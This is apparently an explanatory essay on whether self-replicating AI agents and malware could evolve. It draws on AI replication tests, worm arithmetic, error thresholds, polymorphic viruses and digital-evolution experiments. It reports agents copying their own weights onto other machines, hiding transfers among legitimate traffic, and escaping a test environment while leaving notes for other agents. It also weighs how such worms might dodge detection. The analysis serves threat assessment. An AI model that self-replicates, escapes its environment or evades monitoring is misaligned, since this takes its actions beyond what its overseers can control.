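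None of the three tests showed a small model copying itself from one cheap device to another. Zhou and Freeman write that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when doing them in sequence. In another experiment, agents that inherited notes from earlier copies became better at the task, which is relevant to whether such a population could evolve.

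### The forecast for small models

If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. They think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. They measure the rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score.

The forecast is short-range, so it can soon be checked. It assumes that two models with the same general score are about equally good at replication. Palisade's results cast some doubt on this, because Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 broke into the target about equally often but differed enormously in how often they got a copy to work. A small model might match GLM-5.2 on most benchmarks and still lose track halfway through a long installation. If the forecast is right, a small model could pass the simplified test, in which the devices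 are unprotected.

Speed is a separate obstacle. Anthropic estimated how long installation would take if the agent itself ran on television boxes, based on the number of tokens that agents used during installation. The estimates were 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B. At 0.39 tokens per second, the range for Gemma corresponds to roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. The boxes in the test had 4 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for such devices, and shared a local network. Few households own 15 of them, and a model spread over boxes in different homes would run even more slowly.

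Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 years of agent time. But the agents would work in parallel. A population that doubles every three days grows from a single copy to two million in 21 doublings, or nine weeks.

The worm may not be able to double every three days. Gemma needed 15 boxes to run, so a second copy of the model could not run until 15 more were ready. If the agent took 71 hours over each, that would take 44 days. But instructions that worked on one box should work on an identical one, so presumably only the first box of each type would be slow. The worm would then behave more like an ordinary one until it met an unfamiliar device. This is close to the hybrid that Tom's Hardware considers more practical, in which conventional code does the routine work and calls a model only when something unexpected happens.

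Anthropic also estimated how many model copies a worm could run in a very large outbreak, and how much computing power it would have. Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million machines at its peak, mostly off-brand television boxes. With 15 boxes running each copy of Gemma, the same number of devices could run about 133,000 copies. Together they would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a type of GPU that data centres use in far larger numbers. But 133,000 copies would be a substantial evolving population, although each would take days to do what a data-centre model does in minutes. Newer devices would help the worm, because some security cameras and video-conferencing systems already contain chips designed to run small models.

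### Traffic and soft targets

Security specialists have mostly objected to the size of the weights. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, asked readers to imagine the "noise" of sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports his view that large models would almost certainly be caught before they got out of hand. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a specialist named Watkins says that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that it is not currently feasible for the most powerful models.

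Palisade's larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. Copying it takes at least 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, typical of a data centre or office, and 13 hours from a home that can upload 20 megabits per second.

Palisade accepts that large transfers, unusual GPU activity and network scanning are all visible in principle, but argues that defenders would struggle to tell them from legitimate work, because companies that use AI routinely move and start large models. Copies also used different transfer methods and settings, so there was no single pattern to look for. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public site without being told to, which made the traffic look like any developer's.

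This reply is convincing for companies that run their own AI models. It is much less convincing for other companies, where a sudden transfer of 119 gigabytes to a web server would look odd to anyone monitoring the network. Zhou and Freeman see a trade-off that favours defenders, because a worm that copies itself quickly produces conspicuous traffic and has to slow down to stay hidden. They also note that not every infected device would need to hold the weights. But devices that share a model have to exchange data constantly while it runs, and anyone who checked would notice a television box doing this day and night.

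O'Reilly's other objection is that the tests took place in environments "like soft jelly", so they might be weak evidence about a company with even moderate monitoring. Palisade concedes most of this, but answers that models are getting better at breaking in anyway and that its contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. Dividing the work between experiments this way is reasonable, but success rates measured separately do not show how often an agent in a real outbreak would get through a defended network, find a machine with enough memory and move the weights there unnoticed. All the tests so far made at least one of these steps easy.

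O'Reilly also says that malware has been copying itself for decades, and that the new element is a local language model. Watkins worries less about AI systems roaming the internet than about human attackers who use AI. The two concerns overlap, since a human attacker is the most likely source of the first such worm. Anthropic says that no full rogue replicator exists yet. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026), the company thinks that lightweight agents may take over large numbers of weak devices that human attackers would not bother with.

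Monitoring is also weakest on those devices. A company might well detect a slow worm in time, but the owner of a television box may never check for one. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that many such devices cannot be fixed once someone finds a flaw, and that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. If owners only replace their devices every three years and do nothing else, a replicator that makes one copy every few months would still multiply as long as it kept finding new hosts.

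## How copies come to differ and pass the difference on

Natural selection needs differences between copies, but computers normally copy data exactly. When a file crosses a network, the sender usually adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the data. The receiver recalculates it and discards the data if the two numbers differ. Copies of a worm are therefore almost always identical, as Slammer's were, including their faults.

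A program can evolve only if its copies come to differ and their offspring inherit the differences. These can come from errors that get past the checks, from programs that rewrite themselves, from other programs, or from a language model that edits the code.

### Random errors

Most random changes to a compiled program break it. A processor reads a program as a series of numbers, some of which stand for operations and others for places in memory. One wrong bit can turn an addition into a jump, or send the processor to a place where there is no code. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, instructions also vary in length, so one wrong byte can make the processor misread several of the instructions after it. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) estimate that x86 code tolerates a fraction of a percent of changes. The languages that researchers design for digital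 evolution experiments tolerate between several percent and tens of percent.

Ordinary programs cope much better with random edits to whole statements or instructions. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made hundreds of altered versions of each of 22 programs. Each version had one random edit, which deleted a statement or instruction, copied it to another place, or swapped two of them. The researchers edited only code that the programs' tests ran, because changes to code the tests never ran would have passed automatically. On average, 36.8 percent of a program's altered versions still passed every test, a share the researchers call the program's mutational robustness. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2 percent.

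Weak tests explain only part of the result. In everyday software, whose tests ran about 38 percent of the code on average, 43.7 percent of edits passed. The share was 26.7 percent in four small sorting programs with complete tests and 29.8 percent in four programs with thousands of tests each. The true share of harmless edits is therefore probably closer to 30 percent than to 40. When the researchers examined 35 surviving versions of one sorting program by hand, all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, and six did some unnecessary work.

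The two estimates differ so much because they concern different kinds of error. Schulte and colleagues moved whole instructions around, so every piece they inserted was already a valid instruction. They also converted each edited program into machine code again, which corrected its jump distances. No such correction follows when a bit flips while a worm copies itself. The high estimate would apply to a replicator that shuffled its own instructions, and the low one applies to accidental damage.

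Harmless changes let a lineage move away from its starting point without dying out, even though they do not improve the program. Schulte and colleagues showed this with a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions. They repeatedly edited a population of 100 versions, keeping only edits after which the program still passed its tests. After 250 rounds, they had 100 working versions, each 250 edits away from the original. The versions had also become more robust, partly because they had accumulated useless instructions. Robustness still rose slightly when the researchers did not let the versions grow. A version that far from the original may be one edit away from a useful behaviour that the original could not have reached in one step.

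Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how often random edits help. They planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 harmless variants of each, judging harmlessness by tests that did not reveal the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug. One helpful variant in 5,000 would be enough for a large population of worms. But a planted bug may be easy to repair, whereas a worm facing a patched machine needs a new way in, which it is unlikely to find by rearranging its existing instructions.

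### The error threshold

Errors can also be too frequent for evolution. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated the limit, called the error threshold. Above this mutation rate, selection can no longer preserve the information a replicator carries.

Suppose that the best version of a replicator is *L* symbols long and that copying gets each symbol wrong with probability *u*. A copy is perfect only if all *L* symbols are right, which has a probability of (1 − u)^L. Let σ be the number of offspring the best version leaves for each one that an average mutant leaves, and ignore the rare errors that turn a mutant back into the best version. While the best version is rare, its share of the population changes in each generation by a factor of σ(1 − u)^L. It can therefore survive in the long run only if

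σ(1 − u)^L > 1.

Taking logarithms gives ln σ + L ln(1 − u) > 0. For small *u*, ln(1 − u) is very nearly −u, so the condition becomes

L < ln σ / u.

If the condition holds, the best version settles at a share of (σ(1 − u)^L − 1)/(σ − 1).

If the best version leaves twice as many offspring as the average mutant, and copying gets one instruction in 10,000 wrong, the longest program that selection can maintain has 0.693 × 10,000, or about 6,900, instructions. In a program of 5,000 instructions, 61 percent of copies are perfect, the factor is 1.21, and the best version keeps 21 percent of the population. In a program of 10,000 instructions, only 37 percent of copies are perfect and the factor is 0.74. The best version therefore loses about a quarter of its share every generation and disappears, even though nothing in the population reproduces better.

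Mutational robustness raises the limit, because only harmful errors count toward it. If 36.8 percent of errors are harmless, the program of 10,000 instructions is only as vulnerable as one of 6,320 in which every error is harmful. The factor rises to 1.06, and working versions persist at about 6 percent of the population. This assumes that errors that are harmless alone are also harmless in combination, as they mostly were in the sorting program.

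Accidental errors in real software usually kill the copy, so the best version has few weak mutants to compete with. The limit then depends on how many offspring the worm leaves. If it would leave *R* per generation without errors, it persists only if R(1 − u)^L is above one, which is the same inequality with *R* in place of σ. A worm that would leave two offspring persists as long as errors kill fewer than half of them.

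The threshold looks strictest for worms that carry a language model. Palisade's larger Qwen model takes up 119 gigabytes, or about 950 billion bits. If every bit mattered and σ were 2, copying could get no more than one bit in 1.4 trillion wrong. But the weights can tolerate much more error than that, since engineers routinely round them to save memory and the model still works.

Ordinary computers make copying errors at a rate far below the threshold. If one copy of Code Red in a million had contained an error, the expected number of damaged copies among its 359,000 infections would have been 0.36, and a damaged copy would almost certainly not have worked. Random error might supply enough variation for a replicator with a deliberately unreliable copying routine, but it is far too rare in one that relies on normal file transfers.

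### Changing appearance

Many computer viruses are already designed to produce copies that differ. Anti-virus programs traditionally look for a signature, a sequence of bytes that all copies of a virus share. A polymorphic virus encrypts its main part differently in each copy and varies the short routine that decrypts it, but the decrypted program is always the same. A metamorphic virus rewrites all of its code into an equivalent form, for example by changing the order of steps that don't depend on each other.

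Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation". The copies look different but all do the same things, so none of them spreads faster or gets into machines that the others can't. If defenders learn to recognise the virus by its behaviour, they can detect every copy.

The paper concludes that such copies do not differ in fitness at all, which seems too strong. A scanner may recognise some disguises and miss others, and the copies it misses will last longer. But a polymorphic virus gives each of its offspring a new random disguise, so the offspring of a copy the scanner misses are no safer than any others. Disguise therefore fails Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents. Metamorphic viruses may be a partial exception, because each copy rewrites code that its parent had already rewritten, and some of the parent's form could survive.

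Accidents have occasionally produced better material for selection. Ször, who worked at the anti-virus company Symantec, and his co-authors describe a variant of the Windows virus CIH that arose when random corruption damaged an unimportant part of its code. The variant could still replicate, and most scanners missed it. It copied its damaged code, so its offspring would have inherited the advantage. In another case, a fault in Microsoft Word created thousands of variants by randomly corrupting macro viruses, which spread through the small programs that documents can contain. Many could still spread because they contained instructions to continue after an error, and only the command that copied them had to stay intact.

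So heritable variation has arisen in real malware without a programmer introducing it, and at least once it helped the virus. But the CIH variant gained only a different appearance, and an anti-virus company could deal with it by adding one more signature.

### A proposal for evolving malware

Iliopoulos and colleagues asked whether malware could evolve new abilities as well. They start from experiments with digital organisms, which suggest that evolution works best when 10 to 40 percent of mutations are harmless. When compiled code is corrupted at random, the share is far lower. They therefore imagine a program that changes in larger units, by adopting complete functions that the operating system or other programs already provide. Because these functions already work, adding one should often do no harm and occasionally help. For instance, a program might come to resemble legitimate software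 and so escape detectors that look for suspicious behaviour. Over many generations, such small gains could add up to complex abilities. Iliopoulos and colleagues predict that detection based on behaviour would quickly stop working.

Their argument, which they call a theoretical proof, shows only that the idea is coherent. They did not build such a program or estimate how often an added function would be harmless or useful. By their own account, the few earlier attempts at self-evolving malware, such as a virus called Zellome, had failed. A year later, Schulte and colleagues found that edits reusing working code were harmless about as often as the argument requires, which supports one of its premises. But those edits reused a program's own code, and functions from elsewhere may fit less well.

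The paper's answer to the objection that evolution is slow is more doubtful. In a long-running laboratory experiment, one strain of *E. coli* bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations. The paper suggests that computer viruses could go through that many generations within weeks. They would take three days at Slammer's initial pace of one infection every 8.5 seconds, but more than two years at Code Red's pace of one every 37 minutes. Neither worm could have kept up its pace. Once a worm has infected all the available hosts, a new copy can take hold only when an owner cleans an infected machine, so a generation lasts about as long as an average infection. If infections last a day, 31,500 generations take 86 years.

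Some useful adaptations are easier to evolve than feeding on citrate. The paper mentions complex adaptations that took only tens of generations, and a worm could go through that many. The paper also acknowledges that evolution might make malware milder, as often happens with biological viruses, and that even highly variable malware might share features that would let defenders recognise it.

### Code from other programs

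Horizontal transfer occurs when a heritable trait passes between replicators that are not parent and offspring. This has happened by accident among computer viruses. A virus called Pinfi infected the program files of worms, and the worms then carried it to new machines whenever they copied themselves. Security products did not always detect an infected worm, which helped both the virus and the worm survive. Macro viruses that infected the same document also sometimes merged. The merged viruses still worked, presumably because macros are largely self-contained.

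Transfer can speed up evolution because it brings together improvements that arose separately. Suppose two improvements each arise once in a million copyings. Both will arise in the same copying only once in a trillion. Without transfer, a lineage has to acquire one and then the other, and two lineages with one each will compete until one of the improvements is lost. Transfer allows either lineage to end up with both. Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance in a similar way. A program may also pick up code that it could hardly have evolved, such as a function that took a programmer months to write.

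Code from one program rarely works in another without adjustment. Language models may remove much of this difficulty because they can read and adapt unfamiliar code. They can also exchange plain text. As an example of agents passing on what they have learned, Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* cites OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment earlier in 2026 and left notes for other agents. Any useful trick that spread through the notes did so horizontally, because the agents were not one another's offspring.

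### Changes proposed by a language model

A language model can combine existing code and also write new code to deal with whatever made an attempt fail. People used to do this work for malware. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, gives the example of Mirai, malware that took over routers and cameras in 2016. Mirai ran on several kinds of chip, but a person had to prepare a version for each. Bailey thinks AI worms are new in that they automate this work, but he does not think Anthropic has demonstrated this convincingly.

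Directed changes, such as those a model suggests, need fewer attempts than random ones. If one random edit in 5,000 helps and one in ten of a model's suggestions does, a program needs on average 5,000 random edits or ten suggestions to find a helpful change. But suggestions take much longer to produce. The television boxes in Anthropic's test generated 0.39 tokens per second, so a suggestion of 1,000 tokens would take them 43 minutes, and ten would take seven hours. A program that could make and test a random edit every second would get through 5,000 in less than an hour and a half. On very weak hardware, random editing could therefore be faster for small improvements. A model's advantage is greatest for changes that random editing would practically never produce, such as a way to install itself on an unfamiliar device.

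An agent can also test a change before copying itself. A faulty change then wastes some of the parent's time instead of an offspring, so a replicator could try large changes at a rate far above the error threshold, provided it passed on only the ones that worked. But an agent can test only for what it can observe. It can check whether a new version runs on its own machine, but usually not whether the owner of another machine will notice it. Natural selection would still act on that trait after release.

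Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation in which AI agents rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it, although people ran the operation and refined the agents' procedures.

### Copies that inherited notes

In an inheritance experiment that was part of Anthropic's October 2026 tests, an agent using the small model Qwen3.5-9B had to get a language model running on a device. Later copies of the agent could read the notes that earlier ones had left. The first generation succeeded in 45 percent of attempts. According to Digital Trends, the fifth succeeded in 84 percent. Scripps News reports success "as high as 84%" in later generations, so the figure may be the best result of several rather than the level at which success settled. Because results vary by chance between generations, the best one tends to overstate the usual success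 rate.

The model itself stayed the same. The researchers did not retrain it, so the improvement must have come from the notes or from chance.

If the rest of the replication process were unchanged, going from 45 to 84 percent would multiply an agent's fitness by 1.87. In the table of variants A, B and C near the beginning, C was 1.1 times as fit as A and overtook it after 72 generations. If C were 1.87 times as fit, it would overtake A after 11 generations.

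To tell how much the notes helped, we would need to know what the agents would have achieved without them, but the accounts in Digital Trends, Scripps News and Engadget mention no comparison group. The most informative comparison would be with copies that had the same number of attempts but no notes. A second test could give copies the notes and a device the notes did not cover. If they did no better on it than the first generation, the notes would be instructions for particular hardware rather than a more general skill. A worm could still benefit from such instructions, because a copy that succeeds on one type of television box is likely to meet many more of the same type.

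Zhou and Freeman, who wrote Anthropic's post on the tests, regard this as a form of adaptation. NDTV quotes them as writing that agents are getting better at "passing on their adaptations to future copies of themselves". Bailey disagrees that this is significant. He says worms can be polymorphic, by which he means that they can change their behaviour as well as their appearance, but an AI botnet (a network of hijacked devices) would have to retrain its models to do the same.

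Bailey's standard seems too strict, because evolution does not require changes to the weights. Von Neumann's automaton could evolve because it passed on a description that affected what its offspring did, and notes can play the same role. If something in the notes lets a copy succeed where its parent failed, its behaviour has changed, and its own copies can inherit the change. But Bailey is right that notes do not change the model's underlying ability. They can keep a copy from repeating a mistake, but they probably cannot enable it to do something the model could not do even with good instructions.

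Evolution by natural selection requires inheritance, but it also requires copies with better notes to leave more offspring than copies with worse ones. Without any such competition, success can still rise through accumulated learning, in which every generation adds to the notes and hands them on. Researchers could separate the two processes by picking at random whose notes the next generation receives. If success still rose, learning would be responsible, and if it stopped rising, selection would have been responsible for the earlier rise. Since none of the published descriptions of the experiment mentions competing lineages, its results are better described as accumulated learning.

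The distinction matters less once such agents spread on their own. Copies with useful notes would succeed more often and take hosts that others could have used, so selection would act on the notes even if nobody planned it.

### Inheriting what a parent learned

Lamarckian inheritance is rare in animals because what an animal learns does not change the DNA in its eggs or sperm. But a software agent can add what it has learned to the files it copies, which can spread an improvement much faster than mutation and selection.

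If a population holds steady at 10,000 copies, each lasting one generation, and a random error produces a certain improvement once in a million copyings, the first improved copy appears after 100 generations on average. Even if the improvement raises fitness by 10 percent, a single improved copy has only about an 18 percent chance of founding a lasting lineage, so the first one to do so appears after roughly 570 generations on average. Its lineage then takes about 97 more generations to grow to half the population.

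Now suppose that in each generation, one in ten of the copies without the improvement discovers it for itself and passes it on to its offspring. More than half the population has it after seven generations, and 90 percent after 22. If a generation lasts three days, the improvement reaches half the population in three weeks instead of five and a half years. It would spread this way even if it had no effect on reproduction, because copies without it do not have to die out first.

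The comparison assumes that copies can make the discovery. If their model is not capable enough, the copies will never record the improvement in their notes, while a random error might eventually produce it. So a population that inherits acquired traits could improve rapidly until it reaches the limits of its model, then slow down sharply. It could improve further if the copies found a better model and switched to it.

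Copies can also inherit mistakes. An agent may misunderstand why an attempt succeeded and write down the wrong reason, or record a fix that damages the next type of device. The error threshold also applies to the notes if each copy rewrites them in its own words. With 50 useful facts and a 2 percent chance of garbling each one, only 36 percent of copies receive all of them intact. An agent can avoid garbling the old notes by forwarding the file unchanged and adding to the end, but the file keeps growing, and small models handle long texts badly.

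A real AI botnet might work differently. Bailey expects it to equip most devices with only a small coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. The copies would then have no notes of their own to pass on, so selection among them would have little to act on. An improvement made at the source of those instructions could reach every device at once, faster than through inheritance, but defenders who found the source could cut all the devices off from it.

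## What happened when programs competed in closed digital worlds

Since the 1980s, researchers have let self-copying programs compete inside simulated computers that the programs cannot leave, where a population can go through thousands of generations. These experiments are the best evidence on whether replicators can arise and improve without a designer, and how long the improvement lasts.

### Replicators from random code

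In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without any replicator. They filled a simulated memory, called a soup, with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. In each round, or epoch, the simulator joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and separated the halves again. The programs ran in a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, but two of these copy a byte from one place to another, so a string can overwrite itself or its partner. The simulator did not reward copying, but a string that copied itself onto its partner left two copies in the soup.

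Replicators took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Only 3 of 1,000 shorter runs, of 128 epochs each, ended in a takeover, so replicators were rarely there from the start. When the researchers planted a handwritten replicator, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22 percent of runs, because a partner's code or a mutation could destroy it first. Without random mutations, replicators took over in about half of the long runs. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

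*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, contradicts part of that conclusion. Its test recognises a single replicator, whereas the original team could detect one only after it had taken over. In the interacting soup, the first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million programs. Drawing strings completely at random took 29 million. When half of the random bytes were instructions, it took 450,000, and a further small adjustment reduced this to 94,000. Well-chosen random search therefore finds replicators faster than interaction does. Interaction matters afterwards, because a replicator cannot spread unless it can write to other strings. Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

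A chance of one in 29 million is only slightly worse than the chance of guessing three particular bytes, so it takes little luck for a replicator to appear in this language. In a variant of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. They also appeared in a simulation of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor, where later kinds replaced earlier ones by using better copying instructions.

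No self-replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it was 60 bytes long. Changing the language cut this to 25 bytes, but still no replicator arose in billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be right, a random string would match about once in 10^60 attempts. The real odds are better, because different programs can do the same job, but they were evidently still too low. Length may not be the only obstacle. Two Forth variants that used one long shared memory also produced no replicators, although a handwritten replicator filled the whole memory.

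In the soup, the simulator paired each string with another and let it overwrite its partner. A worm has to find another machine and get into it, which takes far more code than three bytes that arise by chance. Random data on the internet will therefore almost certainly not turn into a worm, so someone will have to write the first replicator. The novelist Peter Watts, whose book *Maelstrom* imagined an internet full of evolving programs, explains in *Some People Just Want to Watch the Internet Burn* (2024) that criminals have not released evolving code because they need malware they can control. He is surprised that nobody has released it just to cause damage.

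### Core War and Tierra

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, players write programs called warriors that fight over a simulated memory, typically of 8,000 cells. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can crash an opponent by placing an invalid instruction where the opponent will run it. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes some warriors that scatter such instructions, some that copy themselves all over the memory, and others that search for opponents before they strike. Warriors can copy themselves during a battle, but people wrote the improved versions.

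Coreworld, a 1990 experiment, ran random instructions in a similar memory. Replicators of only two instructions often took over. A larger replicator that the researchers added died out because its copying introduced too many errors.

The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted programs that could evolve further, so he designed Tierra, a simulated computer in which mutations would be fatal less often (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). Its language has only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. Core War's language has about 10^11, because changing the number in an instruction makes a different instruction, and a mutation can turn one into any of a vast range of others. A jump in Tierra goes to the nearest matching pattern instead of a fixed address, so it may still work after the code around it has moved. Ray also used a simulated computer because he feared that programs evolving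 in real machine code might become viruses or worms that would be difficult to eradicate.

He started with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Its descendants, which he called creatures, soon filled most of the memory, with about 375 alive at a time. A routine called the reaper then killed creatures, mostly old ones and those that caused errors, to make room. Copying flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions. Creatures could not overwrite each other, but they could run each other's code.

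Parasites appeared within the first few million executed instructions. A creature needed about 813 instructions to copy itself, so this was only about ten generations. One flipped bit was enough to produce a parasite. The flip turned a marker in the middle of the program into an end marker, so the creature copied only its first 45 instructions. The offspring had no copying routine but could run a neighbour's.

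Some creatures of 79 instructions then resisted these parasites. Later, a parasite of 51 instructions could live among the resistant creatures, although 14 other parasites of the same size could not. In other runs, "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites extinct by taking over their processors and using them to make more hyper-parasites. The hyper-parasites gave rise to smaller creatures that could copy themselves only next to similar neighbours, and cheaters of 27 instructions then exploited that cooperation.

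This is the closest any of these worlds came to the arms race in the threat model, since the hosts evolved a defence and a parasite got past it. But the hosts, like the parasites, had to wait for a lucky mutation, whereas human defenders can study a parasite and design a countermeasure.

In Tierra, the way Ray divided processor time determined whether small or large creatures had the advantage. When every creature got the same amount, small ones reproduced faster and genomes shrank. The smallest creature had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. The ancestor's genome was only 3.6 times as long, so the smallest creature must also have copied each instruction more efficiently. When Ray favoured large creatures, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions.

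In the longest runs, neither small nor large creatures had a built-in advantage. Genomes stayed around 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, or very roughly 600 to 4,700 generations at the ancestor's pace. Then, within one or two million executed instructions, creatures with genomes of 400 to 800 instructions took over.

Two of these populations died out shortly after their genomes had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the genomes grew, so the share of copies without a copying error fell from at least 92 percent at 80 instructions to between 25 and 57 percent at 1,400. The genomes had probably crossed the error threshold.

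Ray later extended Tierra to a network of computers, so that creatures could move between machines in search of idle processor time. They still ran only inside Tierra's simulated computer, on machines whose owners had installed it, so they did not have to break into a machine to move there.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

The programs in Tierra evolved new ways to exploit each other, but mostly evolved no abilities besides reproduction. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested whether self-copying programs could evolve a complicated ability. They used Avida, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time.

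The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. The researchers sped up any program that could perform one of nine logic functions. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and identifies the positions where they match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it took 19 instructions.

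EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the population the researchers examined most closely, it first appeared in a program of 60 instructions and depended on 35 of them. A single mutation completed it, but nearly all the other necessary instructions were already there, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before the last one had cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU stopped working, so the harmful step had been necessary.

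No particular simpler function was essential. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of them, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34 percent, compared with 46 percent before. But complex functions evolved only when the researchers rewarded at least some simpler ones.

A worm on the internet may often lack such intermediate rewards. If a machine's owner has closed the known way in, a half-complete new attack usually doesn't help a copy get in. Selection could improve other traits more gradually, such as how long a copy stays hidden, because hiding even slightly longer helps. Avida's rewards also multiplied, so a program that performed all nine functions ran about 33 million times as fast as it would have without them.

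### A language model as the editor

*Digital Red Queen* used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and edit Core War programs, known as warriors. The title refers to a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in place. In each round, the model repeatedly edited warriors, and the researchers' software tested every new version in battle. The software kept the best warrior of each behavioural type so that unusual strategies had time to improve. The winner then joined the opponents for the next round.

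Kumar and colleagues first had the model write warriors without evolution. Each beat, on average, only 1.7 percent of 294 warriors written by people. Then they evolved a separate warrior against each of the 294, with 1,000 rounds of editing and testing for each opponent. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96 percent of the human ones. But each was a specialist that beat or tied, on average, only 28 percent of them.

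The warriors came to cope with a wider range of opponents as they evolved against a growing collection of them. One beat or tied 85 percent of the human warriors it met, none of which had taken part in its evolution. This suggests that varied defences could favour copies of a worm that also cope with defences they have never met. Separate runs also produced warriors that behaved more and more alike, although their code remained different. If worms converged in the same way, detectors that look for behaviour might recognise several lineages at once. The convergence was weak, though, and the researchers could see it only by combining many runs.

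The later warriors also changed less from round to round. The experiment's design probably explains part of this, because each new opponent was a smaller share of the total, down to one in ten by the tenth round.

The process was closer to selective breeding than to self-replicators evolving on their own. The researchers' software chose which programs the model would edit to produce the next generation. A warrior could copy itself during a battle, but those copies did not become the next generation.

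### Language models that train their offspring

In Arend Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models*, the replicator is a language model whose genome is a Python program. Running the program builds an untrained language model and trains it to reproduce the program's text. The surrounding software then gives the trained model a fixed opening phrase, and the model writes out the program one byte at a time. The software runs this new text, which builds and trains the next model. As in von Neumann's scheme, the system uses one description twice, as instructions to run and as text to copy. The model picks each byte according to probabilities, so it sometimes picks a wrong one, and these errors serve as mutations.

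The first ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes and built a model with about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze made 20 offspring in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. All the other 17 had lethal errors. If every byte has the same probability *u* of being wrong, independently of the others, then

(1 − u)^1791 = 43/60,

which gives *u* ≈ 0.00019, or one error in about 5,400 bytes. With only 60 copies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 3,400 to one in 8,800. Errors also come in clusters, so this estimates how often a cluster starts. At this rate, a replicator that leaves two offspring per generation could maintain a genome of at most about 3,700 bytes if every error is lethal.

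Claude Opus 5.5, an AI system, wrote this ancestor. Hintze then asked other models to write one. Five of nine leading models produced a genome that could replicate for at least two generations, and so did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models he ran locally succeeded.

Hintze built another ancestor to see whether selection could improve such a replicator. This one copied itself badly but could survive mutations. It stored settings, such as the model's size and how fast it learned, in 48 lines that could change without breaking the program. Each member of a population of 100 had the same amount of computation and used some of it for training and the rest for producing offspring. At first only 5.5 percent of offspring were exact copies, and the population shrank to between 7 and 12 working models in the first three generations. After 16 generations,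 92 percent of offspring were exact copies.

Two mutations caused this improvement. Each deleted a line break, which merged two settings into a line that the program could not read and therefore skipped. The first mutation made the model slightly wider, and the second made it learn faster. The original ancestor made 2 exact copies among 24 offspring, a descendant with the first mutation made 12 among 21, and one with both made 21 among 25. Every working model in the last generation carried both mutations. This shows that selection can improve a self-replicating language model, but the improvement was easy to achieve because the mutations removed settings that Hintze had deliberately chosen to be bad. He also reports only one such population.

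An earlier population died out because Hintze selected parents only for how little computation they used in training. One mutant barely trained its model, so it was very fast but could not produce working offspring. In generation 17, it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots, and the next generation was the last. Under natural selection, a sterile mutant could not have spread, because no one would have kept choosing it as a parent. The result is a warning about breeding replicators with a poor measure of success.

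Traits that did not affect reproduction drifted. In one lineage, Hintze selected for accurate copying that used little computation, and the computation needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The genome also contained a short story that the program never used. Over 300 steps, it lost its title, shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes and changed in meaning. Another lineage carried 100 facts. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. A safeguard written into a replicator could decay in the same way unless it helped the copies reproduce.

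In a third lineage, Hintze selected only for skill at a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. The genome included a routine for varying the part that controlled play. The lineage reached a perfect score after 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one GPU. The same procedure worked about as fast without a language model, so the model did not speed up evolution.

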